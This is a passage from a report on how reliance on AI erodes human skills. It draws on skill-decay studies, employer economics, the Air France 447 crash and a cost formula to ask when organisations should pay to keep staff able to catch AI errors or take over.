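Some firms might want more liability because their clients can't tell from a polished report whether anyone at the firm could have caught the AI's mistakes. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, cites a study of an online job market in which, once language models arrived, written applications became a much weaker guide to who would be considered and almost useless for predicting who would complete the job. Bauer argues that a promise to pay for failures can still signal a firm's skill when its work no longer does, because the promise costs a skilled firm less than an unskilled one.

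A made-up example shows the mechanism. Two firms use the same AI, which fails on one job in ten. The skilled firm catches 80% of the failures and the unskilled one catches 20%. Clients can prove half of the failures that get through, and each firm considers promising €10,000 for every proven one. The expected cost per job is

0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 × €10,000 = €100

for the skilled firm, and

0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × €10,000 = €400

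for the unskilled one. If clients will pay €250 more per job for the promise, the skilled firm gains €150 by making it and the unskilled firm would lose €150. A client who sees the promise can infer the skill.

As AI improves, firms must promise larger payments to send the same signal. If the AI failed on one job in a hundred, the expected costs would be €10 and €40, and the firms would have to promise €100,000 to restore the old gap of €300. At some point the promise exceeds what a firm could pay, and clients have no reason to believe it.

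Contract law also limits how much a firm can promise to pay. If each failure costs the client €5,000 and the client can prove only half of the failures, the firm has to promise €10,000 per proven failure for the client to break even on average. Courts in common-law countries may refuse to enforce a sum far above the loss because they regard it as a penalty. Bauer assumes that American courts would allow no more than the loss and that English courts would allow more. Firms that can't promise enough could instead keep better records, so that clients can prove more of the failures. In German child protection, where the state takes on the liability, a provider's promise would signal nothing.

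Insurance can also make the promise a less reliable sign of skill. If an insurer covered the whole promise and charged both firms the average cost of €250, the unskilled firm could make the promise as cheaply as the skilled one. Bauer (2026) concludes in *Insuring the Fallback* that larger insurance policies do not widen the range of jobs on which a promise can distinguish the two firms, unless the insurer audits the skill, for example by inspecting training logs, emergency drills and staff rotas. An audited firm would pay a premium that reflected its own ability. Some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from general liability policies.

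Both papers present mathematical models, and Bauer acknowledges that the figures for particular professions and countries illustrate the theory rather than estimate what the law does. Bauer also founded and runs a compliance consultancy, which could benefit if firms decided to buy proof of human skill. That interest is no reason to reject the logic, which anyone can check, but nobody has yet shown that clients read liability terms this way.

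The promise also may not show that a firm's staff are skilled. A firm that uses a second AI to catch the first one's failures would have the same low costs as a firm that keeps its staff in practice, so it could make the same promise. Its clients might not mind, unless they also relied on the firm to keep working when its AI was unavailable.

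## What does it take to keep a skill, and who will pay for it?

A firm that promises to pay for its AI's mistakes is counting on staff to catch them, and that may take skills they no longer practise every day. Their ability to do it depends on how quickly those skills fade and how much practice it takes to keep them.

### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists usually study how skills fade by teaching people a task, leaving them without practice for a time, and testing them again. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) pooled 189 such results from 53 articles. People had lost almost nothing immediately after training, but after more than a year without practice they scored 1.4 standard deviations lower on average. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person after that gap would be at about the 8th percentile of people who have just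 finished training.

Skill at cognitive tasks, such as solving problems and making decisions, faded more than skill at physical tasks that depend on strength or coordination. Some researchers had expected the opposite, because people can rehearse a mental task in their heads. Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which people practiced this way, so a radiologist who still discusses scans with colleagues might lose less skill than these results suggest.

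The larger and more recent *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 results from 457 reports, all on skills with a physical component. People lost 0.08 standard deviations of accuracy and 0.06 of speed for each month without practice. They had lost half the accuracy they gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after 13 months. Someone who returns to a task after a long break may therefore look fluent while making more mistakes than before.

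These rates give a rough idea of how often people need to practise. A hospital that could accept a drop in accuracy of a quarter of a standard deviation would have to schedule practice about every three months. But the rates are averages over very different tasks, and about 88% of the results that Arthur and colleagues pooled came from laboratories. Researchers don't even have a definitive answer to how much skill people retain, according to *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024).

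Experts probably forget more slowly than the people in these studies, most of whom had only just learned the task. People who keep practising after they first get a task right, which psychologists call overlearning, remember it for longer. Earlier reviews cited by Arthur and colleagues suggest that this extra practice affects retention more than anything else. A doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies has had far more practice than it takes to get one right. Most people who work with AI also keep doing part of the task, whereas the studies measured what happens when people stop completely.

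The way an employer tests a skill also affects how much of it seems to remain. Arthur and colleagues found less loss when people only had to recognise the right answer than when they had to produce it. Someone who reviews AI output all day might still pick the better of two diagnoses but struggle to make a diagnosis themselves. A multiple-choice test would miss that problem, so it is a poor way to check whether staff could take over from the AI.

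### Ways to keep in practice

The simplest way to keep a skill is to practise it without AI. The consultancy BCG describes an Indian bank that holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of every month, with case studies, design exercises and team reviews. It also describes an American telecommunications company that is introducing a yearly event at which teams have three days to build something without AI. The retention studies suggest that monthly practice is often enough for many skills and that yearly practice is not. People also perform best in conditions like those in which they practised, so bank staff who might have to assess loans by hand should practise assessing loans. BCG gives no figures on whether either programme preserves skills.

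The colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether a lot of unaided work is enough to keep the skill. Doctors at the Polish centres still did 47% of their examinations without the software, far more than any monthly session would provide, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The rate did not fall at the Japanese centre, where half the examination units had no software.

Ordinary colonoscopies without AI may be poor training because doctors seldom learn which polyps they missed. The software could instead hide its marks while the doctor searches a stretch of bowel, then show them before the doctor moves on. The doctor would practise the whole search and learn what they had missed in time to remove it.

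People can practise on every case without giving up the AI's help if they commit to their own judgement before seeing the AI's, though this takes time. It may also help them catch errors, because they look for themselves before the AI's answer can narrow their search. BCG reports that the oil company Shell requires junior staff to frame a problem and produce a first analysis before they use AI. Early results reportedly include better questions and faster progress towards independent work, but BCG describes no comparison group. If nobody looks at the first answers, people in a hurry may enter anything to see the AI's, so employers should score at least some of them.

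Simulators let people practise for failures that are too rare or dangerous to rehearse on the job. They don't have to be elaborate, since research cited by Arthur and colleagues suggests that a training device's appearance matters much less than whether it makes people do the same things they do at work. Pilots could use a laptop to practise keeping track of their position, one of the skills that seem to fade most when automation flies the aircraft. Flying by hand on real flights probably keeps their control of the aircraft accurate, but the evidence comes from comparing pilots, not from a trial that gave some of them more practice.

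Airports use planted test cases to keep baggage screeners alert. Real weapons are so rare that a screener could work for years without seeing one, and people tend to miss things they rarely find. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells the screener afterwards whether they spotted them. An employer could do the same with errors in AI output, as long as somebody removed the ones that reviewers missed. If a reviewer caught 30 of 40 planted errors, the employer could be fairly confident that the reviewer's true catch rate for such errors was between 60% and 86%. Some companies already use "AI failure drills", in which trainees face invented facts and unexpected answers, according to BCG. But people in a drill expect mistakes, so it measures their ability to catch errors rather than how often they catch them on a normal day.

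With any of these methods, an employer can't tell whether skill is holding up unless it separately measures people's work without AI, because a good tool will hide any decline in their results with AI. But most people don't handle enough cases for their unaided work to be measured reliably. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's adenoma detection rate from 28% to 22%, a hospital would need about 800 unaided examinations from before the fall and 800 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before the software arrived, so each set would take nearly five years at that pace. A hospital would do better to pool its doctors' results, or to test each doctor on recorded examinations that all contain known polyps.

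### Telling people how they use the AI

Employers can also try to change how people use AI when it is on. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 704 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test without AI. During practice, four of the five groups had an AI assistant that gave only guidance unless participants asked for the answer.

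Two of those groups received metacognitive feedback, which prompts people to think about their own thinking. After each problem, a short message described how they had used the assistant and what that meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell them to use the AI less. Two groups, one of which also received the feedback, earned points for effort. The points had no cash value. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they had used no AI or asked only for guidance, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

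| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct on the test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Overall, people who received feedback asked for the full answer about five percentage points less often and scored about five points higher on the test. Maier and colleagues estimate odds ratios of 0.47 for asking for an answer (95% interval 0.22 to 1.00) and 1.51 for getting a test question right (0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant on the one-sided tests they had planned, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. Both would have narrowly missed significance on ordinary two-sided tests, so the findings are promising but need repeating.

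The feedback seems to have worked by breaking the habit of asking for one answer after another. About as many people asked for at least one answer with feedback as without it, but those who had just asked for an answer asked again on the next problem 56% of the time with feedback and 70% without it. The points led people to use the assistant less, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores. An employer that only discourages AI use might therefore see its staff use it less without becoming any more skilled.

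Access to the assistant did no significant harm in this experiment, unlike in the earlier one on fractions by Liu and colleagues. Maier and colleagues suggest that having to ask for the answer discouraged people from doing so. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for it, whereas most AI users in the earlier experiment said they had mainly wanted answers. Even with feedback, people who used AI did about as well on the test as those who had practised without it. The experiment lasted one session and tested a skill that people were learning or relearning, so it doesn't show that the feedback messages would keep an expert in practice for years.

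### How much of the work must people do themselves?

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, derive a formula for how much of the work people must do to keep their skill steady, and Bauer applies it to five occupations. Suppose a person works on a share *h* of cases and leaves the rest to the AI. They forget at a rate *γ* through the cases they leave. They learn at a rate *φ* from the cases they work on, but only when the AI fails, which it does in a share *π* of cases. Their skill stays level when learning balances forgetting:

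*φ* × *π* × *h* = *γ* × (1 − *h*)

Solving for *h* gives

*h* = *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*)

If people learn and forget at the same rate, this becomes 1 / (1 + *π*). To maintain their skill, they have to work on 77% of cases if the AI fails in 30% of them, and 91% if it fails in 10%. As failures become rarer, people learn less from each case on average, so they need to work on more cases. Bauer calls this the reliability paradox.

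Bauer also sets different rates of learning and forgetting for each occupation, and gets 75% for software developers and 92% for radiologists. A radiology department that followed the 92% figure would give up most of the time AI could save. The rates are rough assumptions, but raising or lowering the radiologists' rate of forgetting by half still gives a result between 85% and 94%.

Much more depends on the assumption that people learn only when the AI fails. Bauer considers what happens if checking a correct output also teaches them something, a fraction *κ* of what they learn from a failure. The formula becomes

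*h* = *γ* / (*φ*(*π* + *κ*(1 − *π*)) + *γ*)

The table shows the share of cases people have to work on if they learn and forget at the same rate.

| What checking a correct output teaches | AI fails in 30% of cases | AI fails in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (*κ* = 0) | 77% | 91% |
| Half as much as a failure (*κ* = 0.5) | 61% | 65% |
| As much as a failure (*κ* = 1) | 50% | 50% |

If correct outputs teach half as much as failures, the more reliable AI requires four percentage points more human work instead of 14. Bauer thinks *κ* is close to zero, citing the experiment in which wrong AI suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists. But that experiment didn't test what the radiologists learned from checking.

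The assumption fits AI-off practice even less well. A radiologist who reads a scan alone gets practice whether or not the AI would have read it correctly, so the AI's failure rate no longer matters. The share of cases people need to work on themselves depends only on how fast they learn and forget. If they learn and forget at the same rate, they need to work on half the cases. If working on a case adds nine times as much skill as leaving one to the AI takes away, one case in ten is enough.

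The formula also leaves out how many cases a person sees. A radiologist who reads a tenth of 10,000 scans a year unaided still reads 1,000 that way, or four or five every working day. The retention studies, by contrast, followed people who had stopped practising altogether, often for months. The formula helps show how a reliable AI can deprive people of practice, but a hospital shouldn't use it to set a quota.

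### Why employers may spend too little

Practice reduces an employer's output now, while the benefit comes later and may go to someone else. Singh and colleagues model a firm whose staff do worse work than its AI when the AI is working. If workers can't leave, the firm's only reason to keep them in practice is that it will need them when the AI fails.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the firm's workers complete 60% of tasks correctly without AI and that practice would raise this to 70%. If the AI is unavailable 5% of the time, the extra skill adds 0.05 × 10, or half a percentage point, to the firm's average output. The firm will not provide the practice if it reduces output by a full point. If the AI were unavailable 20% of the time, the skill would add two points and the practice would be worthwhile. The firm therefore has less reason to provide practice when the AI is more reliable,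 even though its workers may then need more of it.

But workers can usually leave and take their skill to a competitor. In one of Singh and colleagues' examples, two otherwise identical firms hire from the same pool of workers. One involves its workers fully, and the other leaves as much as it can to the AI. When workers later choose again between the firms, some trained by the first move to the second. The second firm ends up earning about 3.6% more per worker than the firm that paid for the training.

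Competition for workers can also encourage practice. If firms in an industry pay similar wages, one of them can attract people by offering a job that keeps their skills up. Singh and colleagues find that firms would mostly offer this to workers who are already nearly as good as the AI, because involving them reduces output only slightly and extra skill raises their future pay the most. A firm with no competitors for its staff would instead give the most practice to its least skilled workers, because their skills cost the least to improve. Competition may therefore help experienced staff while leaving beginners with less practice.

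*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) shows that a firm may let its workers' skill decline even if its AI never fails and its workers never leave. In their model, a worker who uses AI for a share *u* of the work gradually moves towards a skill level of 1 − *u*, where 1 is their full potential, so someone who uses AI for half their work ends up with half the skill they could have had.

In the simplest version, the AI adds the same amount to output whatever the worker's skill. Output is then

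*s* + *au* − *u*²

where *s* is the worker's skill and *a* is how useful the AI is. The last term reflects the fact that people hand over the easiest tasks first, so each further task gains less. Suppose that *a* is 1, that skill closes 30% of the gap to its new level each year, and that the manager values output about 10% less for each year they have to wait for it. The manager's best choice is to have the worker use AI for 12.5% of the work.

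A fully skilled worker produces 1 unit without AI. AI immediately raises this to 1.109, a gain of 11%. Skill then gradually falls to 0.875 and output to 0.984, 1.6% below its original level. Output takes almost seven years to drop below that level. A manager who discounts the future at 10% a year comes out ahead by adopting the AI, because the early gains outweigh the later losses. But someone whose pay follows their output, and who discounts the future at less than about 4% a year, would have been better off if the firm had never adopted it. Caosun and Aral call this the augmentation trap.

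Managers who expect to move on soon will have their workers use AI more. In an example by Caosun and Aral, a manager planning three years ahead has a worker use AI for 26% of the work, while the worker, planning ten years ahead, would choose 14%. The worker's skill eventually settles at about three-quarters of its potential under the manager's choice and 86% under their own. The firm also has little reason to consider what the skill is worth to the worker in other jobs. A software engineer in a city with many employers loses more from heavy AI use than one in a town with a single employer, and so has more reason to resist it.

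The trap could disappear if AI improves quickly enough. In the example above, the long-run loss turns into a gain once *a* exceeds 1.25, and AI may well improve that much in less than seven years. But the model leaves out the value of having someone who can take over when the AI fails. It shows that a well-informed manager can have good reasons to let skill decline, but not how often this happens.

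Some workers may lose far more skill than others. Caosun and Aral find that if AI helps weaker workers most, those who start below a certain skill level may come to rely on it completely and lose all their skill, while those who start above that level reach their full potential. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) use a different model, in which AI leads people to put in less effort and so learn less, and also find that workers can split into high-skill and low-skill groups. They recommend remedial training and making the AI slightly less convenient to use, as Maier and colleagues did by making people ask for the answer.

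There is some evidence that companies are doing little about deskilling. In BCG's survey of 70 senior executives, half said they had already seen it in their organisations, but only one company in ten had a strategy or targeted programme to address it. A third had never explicitly discussed it. These are executives' impressions, and BCG sells advice on such problems.

Workers could practice in their own time or accept lower wages at a firm that provides practice. Economists have long argued that employees will pay for training they can use in another job. But much of the benefit of a doctor's unaided skill goes to patients, so neither the doctor nor the hospital has reason to pay for as much practice as patients need. A rule that applies to every employer can help, because then no employer can save money by leaving the training to a competitor. The US rule on manual flying does this for airlines,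 and passengers presumably pay for it in their fares.

### A few specialists or everyone?

An employer can cut the cost by keeping the skill in a few people. Suppose a hospital has time for its radiologists to read 1,000 scans a year without AI. Split among 20 radiologists, that is about one scan a week each, while four radiologists would each read about one every working day. When practice time is this limited, the four will probably stay sharper than the 20 would.

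Specialists can serve as the fallback if the work can wait for them, as tax reports usually can, or if someone can send it to them. If the work can't wait, the employer needs a specialist on duty at all times. Covering one post for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, allowing for holidays and sick leave.

Specialists are less help with errors that only the person doing the job could catch, such as a polyp that the software fails to mark. A more skilled colleague could review a sample of recordings to find out how often this happens, but that would protect only later patients. So a hospital could rely on a few people to read scans without AI during outages, but if it depends on its colonoscopists to catch polyps the software misses, all of them have to stay good at searching for polyps.

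The specialists also need successors. If a hospital keeps ten and each works for 25 years, one will retire every two and a half years on average. If it takes five years to train a replacement, the hospital needs at least two people in training at any time, and more if some drop out. Before the hospital needs them, those trainees have to spend years doing work that the AI could do faster.

Many employers may stop providing that training without noticing any effect. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's senior staff use AI well because they developed their judgement before they had AI, and that the supply of people to replace them is shrinking. Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. There, people can become senior only by practising on work that the AI doesn't cover, which shrinks as the AI improves.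 A firm therefore stops producing experts unless it deliberately gives that work to juniors and makes them answerable for it.

In Catrinescu's main projection, the firm loses no output until 2032. By 2035 it has lost only 1.5% of its output but 41% of its capacity to do the work that AI can't. By 2050 those losses reach 9% and 79%. These figures depend on how quickly AI absorbs what experts know but have never written down, and Catrinescu acknowledges that nobody has measured that speed.

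Catrinescu also cites U.S. payroll data suggesting that fewer young people are getting a start. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap. The cause is less certain, and the European Central Bank attributes the weak job market for young people in the euro area to a general economic slowdown.

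Employers could jointly pay for a pool of specialists, much as the accounting firm relied on outside consultants. This would also make it harder for one firm to benefit from another's training without paying. But a pool large enough for one firm's outage may be far too small if all the firms use the same model and its supplier fails or a government withdraws it, because they would all need the specialists at once.

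## How do the stakes decide whether a skill is worth its cost?

A pool of specialists could not have helped the crew of Air France flight 447, because nobody could have reached them in time. On 1 June 2009, their Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. The plane's autopilot was ordinary automation, not AI, but the crash shows what can happen when a failure is serious, urgent and impossible to undo.

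### Air France 447

The emergency lasted four minutes and 23 seconds. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, which measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, so two co-pilots were in charge. The one at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft lost speed as it climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000. Forty-six seconds into the emergency, a continuous alarm began to warn of an imminent stall, in which the wings stop providing enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot kept raising it.

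The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. By then the aircraft was falling at 10,000 feet a minute, and BEA thinks that probably only the most purposeful crew could still have saved it. Yet the ice had disrupted each pilot's speed display for a minute at most. When BEA simulated the start of the emergency without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft slowly rolled to the left but hardly changed its pitch or height.

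The two co-pilots had almost 9,500 flying hours between them, but neither had trained in flying by hand at high altitude. They had practised stalls only at lower altitudes, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. Long experience with the autopilot could not preserve a skill they had never learned, so their difficulty was at least partly never-skilling.

With more time, the captain could have come back and worked out what was wrong, but each second of climbing made the mistake harder to reverse. On a ship that had lost its speed reading, the same confusion might have delayed the crew by an hour.

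Earlier incidents gave little sign of the danger. BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or similar A340s had lost reliable speed readings while cruising. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and BEA found no sign that any crew had followed the official procedure, but every aircraft stayed within its safe limits. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if one crew in five would lose control in this situation, 13 crews in a row would all keep control about 5% of the time.

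Replacing the probes was another possible remedy, besides better training. Airbus and Air France had already decided to switch to another model, and the first aircraft got its new probes two days before the crash.

### Weighing the benefit against the upkeep

An organisation can compare the harm a skill prevents with the resources needed to maintain it. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposed a similar test for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. The test weighs how often each would miss a failure or raise a false alarm, how serious those mistakes would be, and how common failures are.

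The formula below is this report's own illustration, not an established method. It compares two groups of people who use the same AI, one that can still do the work without it and one that no longer can.

Some cases come up while the AI is unavailable and can't wait until it is back. If these make up a share *u* of *N* cases a year, and people get a share *e*₀ of them wrong without the skill and *e*₁ with it, then keeping the skill prevents *N* × *u* × (*e*₀ − *e*₁) errors a year.

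The AI handles the remaining cases and gets a share *a* of them wrong. People catch a share *d*₀ of its errors without the skill and *d*₁ with it. But confident people may also override the AI when it is right. People override a share *f*₀ of its correct outputs without the skill and *f*₁ with it. For each case the AI handles, the skill therefore prevents *a*(*d*₁ − *d*₀) errors and adds (1 − *a*)(*f*₁ − *f*₀).

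If a wrong result causes an average loss of *L*, and upkeep costs *M* a year, the skill's yearly value is

*V* = *N* × *L* × {*u*(*e*₀ − *e*₁) + (1 − *u*)[*a*(*d*₁ − *d*₀) − (1 − *a*)(*f*₁ − *f*₀)]} − *M*

Urgency affects *u*, because only cases that can't wait count towards it. Seriousness and irreversibility affect *L*. A mistake causes a smaller loss if somebody can correct it next week than if nobody can.

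Suppose a clinic has the following figures, all of them invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *N* | Cases a year | 10,000 |
| *L* | Loss per wrong result | €5,000 |
| *u* | Share of cases that are urgent and arrive without the AI | 0.5% |
| *e*₀, *e*₁ | Unaided error rate, skill lost and kept | 30%, 10% |
| *a* | AI's error rate | 4% |
| *d*₀, *d*₁ | Share of AI errors caught, skill lost and kept | 20%, 50% |
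| *f*₁ − *f*₀ | Extra share of correct outputs that skilled staff wrongly override | 0.5% |
| *M* | Yearly upkeep | €250,000 |

The next table shows what the skill is worth to this clinic now, if the AI improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, and if the better AI is also unavailable for 5% of cases that can't wait.

| Per year | AI wrong in 4% | AI wrong in 1% | AI wrong in 1%, absent for 5% |
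|---|---|---|---|
| Errors prevented while the AI is absent | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 |
| Extra AI errors caught | 119.4 | 29.9 | 28.5 |
| Extra correct outputs wrongly overridden | 47.8 | 49.3 | 47.0 |
| Net errors prevented | 81.6 | −9.4 | 81.5 |
| Value before upkeep | €408,000 | −€47,000 | €407,000 |
| Value after upkeep | +€158,000 | −€297,000 | +€157,000 |

When the AI is wrong in 4% of cases, most of the skill's value comes from catching errors. When it is wrong in only 1%, skilled staff have far fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to override by mistake, so they do more harm than good while the AI is running. The clinic is still better off with the better AI, but it has less reason to pay for maintaining the skill.

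If the AI is also unavailable more often, the skill is worth about as much as it was at first, but now because people need it to do the work when the AI can't. Singh and colleagues distinguish an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. People have fewer errors to catch when an AI is more capable, but they still have to take over just as often unless it also becomes more reliable.

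An absence rate of 0.5% is already high for urgent cases, because it would mean that the AI was unavailable for 0.5% of the year and that none of the cases arriving then could wait or go elsewhere. Designers can often make failures less urgent. Singh and colleagues mention Waymo's driverless cars, which call a remote specialist when the road ahead is ambiguous. Unlike an airliner, a car can usually stop while it waits for an answer.

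### When higher stakes make no difference

In the formula, *L* multiplies everything in the curly brackets, so higher stakes make a benefit or a harm larger but can't turn one into the other. People often argue that staff should keep a skill because lives depend on the work, but that alone doesn't show that keeping it does more good than harm.

For example, when the clinic's AI is wrong in 1% of cases, keeping the skill adds 9.4 errors a year. If each error costs €50,000 instead of €5,000, the yearly loss from keeping the skill grows from €297,000 to about €720,000.

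Higher stakes can justify a skill's upkeep when the skill prevents more errors than it adds. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the other figures are as in the first table, the skill prevents about 21 errors a year. That doesn't justify €250,000 in upkeep if each error costs €5,000, but it does once an error costs more than about €12,000. For this clinic, the skill isn't worth keeping at any stakes if the AI's error rate is below about 1.3%, and it is already worth keeping at €5,000 an error if the rate is above about 3%. Between those rates, an error has to cost more than €5,000 for the skill to be worth keeping.

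Errors often differ in cost, but this reasoning assumes they are all equally costly. Suppose an error costs €50,000 when the AI is absent and €5,000 otherwise, perhaps because the AI tends to fail in emergencies. The skill would then be worth about €153,000 a year after upkeep, even with the AI wrong in only 1% of cases and absent for 0.5%. The clinic therefore has to know which errors are expensive, because high stakes during an outage favour keeping the skill, while high stakes from wrongly rejecting good advice count against it.

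An organisation can also keep people ready to take over while restricting their power to override the AI when it is working. In the last column of the table, wrong overrides outnumber the extra errors that skilled staff catch. If no one, skilled or not, could override the AI on their own, the skill's value would rise from €157,000 to €250,000, all of it from fallback.

The restriction would add almost no errors overall at this clinic. Its skilled staff catch half of the AI's 95 errors, or about 48, but they also override at least 47 correct outputs. A complete ban on overrides might still be unwise, and could conflict with laws that require an overseer to be able to override the system. The clinic could instead have a second person review each disagreement with the AI, and let anyone switch the AI off if it has plainly broken down.

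The result also depends on whose losses count. If the clinic bears only €2,000 of each €5,000 loss and patients bear the rest, the skill in the first example costs the clinic €87,000 a year more than it saves. The clinic would drop the skill, although it is worth €158,000 a year to the clinic and its patients combined.

Courts can make organisations bear more of the loss, but perhaps not enough. In May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over flight 447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the presiding judge said the lower court had ignored the chain of causes that led to the pilots' actions. AP's *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026) reports that Air France was accused, among other things, of not training crews for icing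 of the probes. The court fined each company €225,000, the legal maximum, which is less than €1,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal. The fine alone would have given an airline little reason to pay for training, though compensation claims and damage to their reputations may cost the companies far more.

### Arithmetic, colonoscopy and legal citation

Long division isn't worth practicing regularly for most adults, even though practice takes only a few minutes. They would rarely need the skill to catch an error or to work through an outage, and little would be at stake when they did.

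But the result changes for a nurse working out a drug dose if *a* includes wrong answers caused by entering the wrong calculation. Roughly estimating the dose catches the worst of these errors, and the skill takes little practice to maintain, so it makes sense to apply the formula to estimation and long division separately rather than to arithmetic as a whole.

In colonoscopy, the harm from lost skill depends largely on how often doctors work without the software. A clinic that always uses it may rarely have to do an urgent examination without it, since doctors can usually rebook. But the Polish centres were still doing 47% of their examinations without it. If lost skill explains the whole fall of six percentage points in their unaided detection rate, for every 1,000 examinations, doctors found no adenoma in about 28 patients in whom they would previously have found one. Most adenomas never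 become cancer, so the average loss per patient is much smaller than the cost of treating a cancer, but a few of those patients could die.

Doctors use the same skill to find polyps that the software misses, and they seldom do much harm by looking harder at an unmarked area. Both parts of the formula therefore support keeping the skill if it would otherwise fade.

It is still uncertain whether using AI makes doctors worse at searching without it, since the Norwegian and Japanese studies found no clear decline. Bauer uses the Polish result as one figure for calibrating a model, not as proof that AI caused the decline. If doctors' ordinary work keeps them just as good at searching, extra practice prevents no errors and any money a hospital spends on it is wasted. A hospital could start by measuring how well its doctors search without AI, and pay for more practice only if their performance falls.

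Checking that a cited legal case exists is worth doing even when the AI seldom invents cases and the client has little at stake, because the check almost never leads anyone to reject a real case and the skill takes hardly any effort to maintain.

Learning to check what a case or statute means, as somebody needed to do in *Ayinde*, takes years of training. Lawyers have little need for this skill as a fallback outside court, because a firm can usually wait a day for its research tool to come back, though a judge may want an immediate answer during a hearing. The skill is valuable mainly because people without it would struggle to notice a misreading, and a client can lose their home or liberty as a result. If legal AI eventually misreads the law less often than lawyers wrongly correct its readings, that reason will weaken, but lawyers will still have to answer questions in court.

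### Probabilities nobody knows

The formula looks more exact than it is. In the first example, the skill is worth €158,000 a year if skilled staff wrongly override an extra 0.5% of correct outputs, but nothing if they wrongly override an extra 0.83%. A clinic would have to review thousands of cases to tell the two rates apart.

The hospital also can't measure some of the numbers directly yet, because they are for groups that don't exist, such as staff who have relied on AI for 20 years. It can study staff elsewhere or people who have been away from the work, but neither group is quite the same.

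Assumptions about rarely used skills can go untested for a long time. According to BEA, aviation's safety rules relied on pilots still recognising an approaching stall years after basic training, although a pilot might meet only a few in a whole career. The rules also assumed that crews would quickly identify a loss of airspeed readings and manage it. Regulators had classed that failure as "major", and BEA concluded that the crash did not support the assumptions behind that rating.

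An organisation that is unsure of its figures can keep a skill while it gathers better ones. Suppose the clinic thinks its AI is equally likely to be wrong in 4% of cases or in 1%, and a year of testing will show which. On average, keeping the skill for that year costs €69,000 more than it saves. But if the clinic drops the skill, it would need five years to rebuild it. If the AI turned out to be wrong in 4% of cases, the clinic would lose €158,000 a year over those five years, or €791,000. Because the chance of this is one half, the expected loss is about €395,000. That is more than €69,000, so keeping the skill until the result is known is the better choice.

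This is a reason to delay dropping a skill, not to keep every skill forever. The clinic should drop the skill if the tests show that the skill does more harm than good, and it needs to decide before testing what result would persuade it. The argument is much weaker for a skill that people can relearn in a week.

Some people doubt that numbers can capture good judgement at all. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about the armed forces, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that experienced people respond to morally important features of a situation that nobody can reduce to rules. A targeting system might correctly identify an enemy soldier who is a lawful target, but miss a reason not to attack. The formula would count that output as correct and an officer who overrode it as mistaken.

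That is a serious objection to judging people only by how often they agree with a fixed answer. Wood and Rebera go further and suggest that if these human abilities could be written down as rules, somebody would probably have built them into the machines. But modern AI learns many things from examples without anyone writing down the rules, so the lack of a rule doesn't show that a machine can't learn these abilities. An organisation can also test judgement without reducing it to rules, for instance by asking several experienced officers to review decisions without knowing whether a person or a machine made them. An organisation that can't agree on what counts as a wrong decision shouldn't use the formula for that decision.

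### Failures that come together

The formula uses yearly averages, so, like an availability percentage, it can give the same result for many short failures as for one long one. In the first example, 50 urgent cases a year arrive while the AI is unavailable. The average would be the same if the AI never failed for 19 years and then was unavailable for 1,000 urgent cases in the twentieth. In that year, staff who had lost the skill would make 300 errors, compared with 100 for staff who had kept it.

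The formula gives the same value whether errors are spread out or clustered, but clustered errors are probably worse. A hospital that makes six wrong diagnoses a week may correct some of them before they do harm. If it makes hundreds within a few weeks, it may not have enough staff to find and recall the patients, so each error causes a greater loss.

A crew's safeguards can fail together, just as two AI suppliers can. On flight 447, the written procedure could help only after the crew had steadied the aircraft and identified the problem, which they never managed to do. BEA calls this a "common failure mode". The speed readings also shared a weakness, because ice blocked all three of the probes they relied on.

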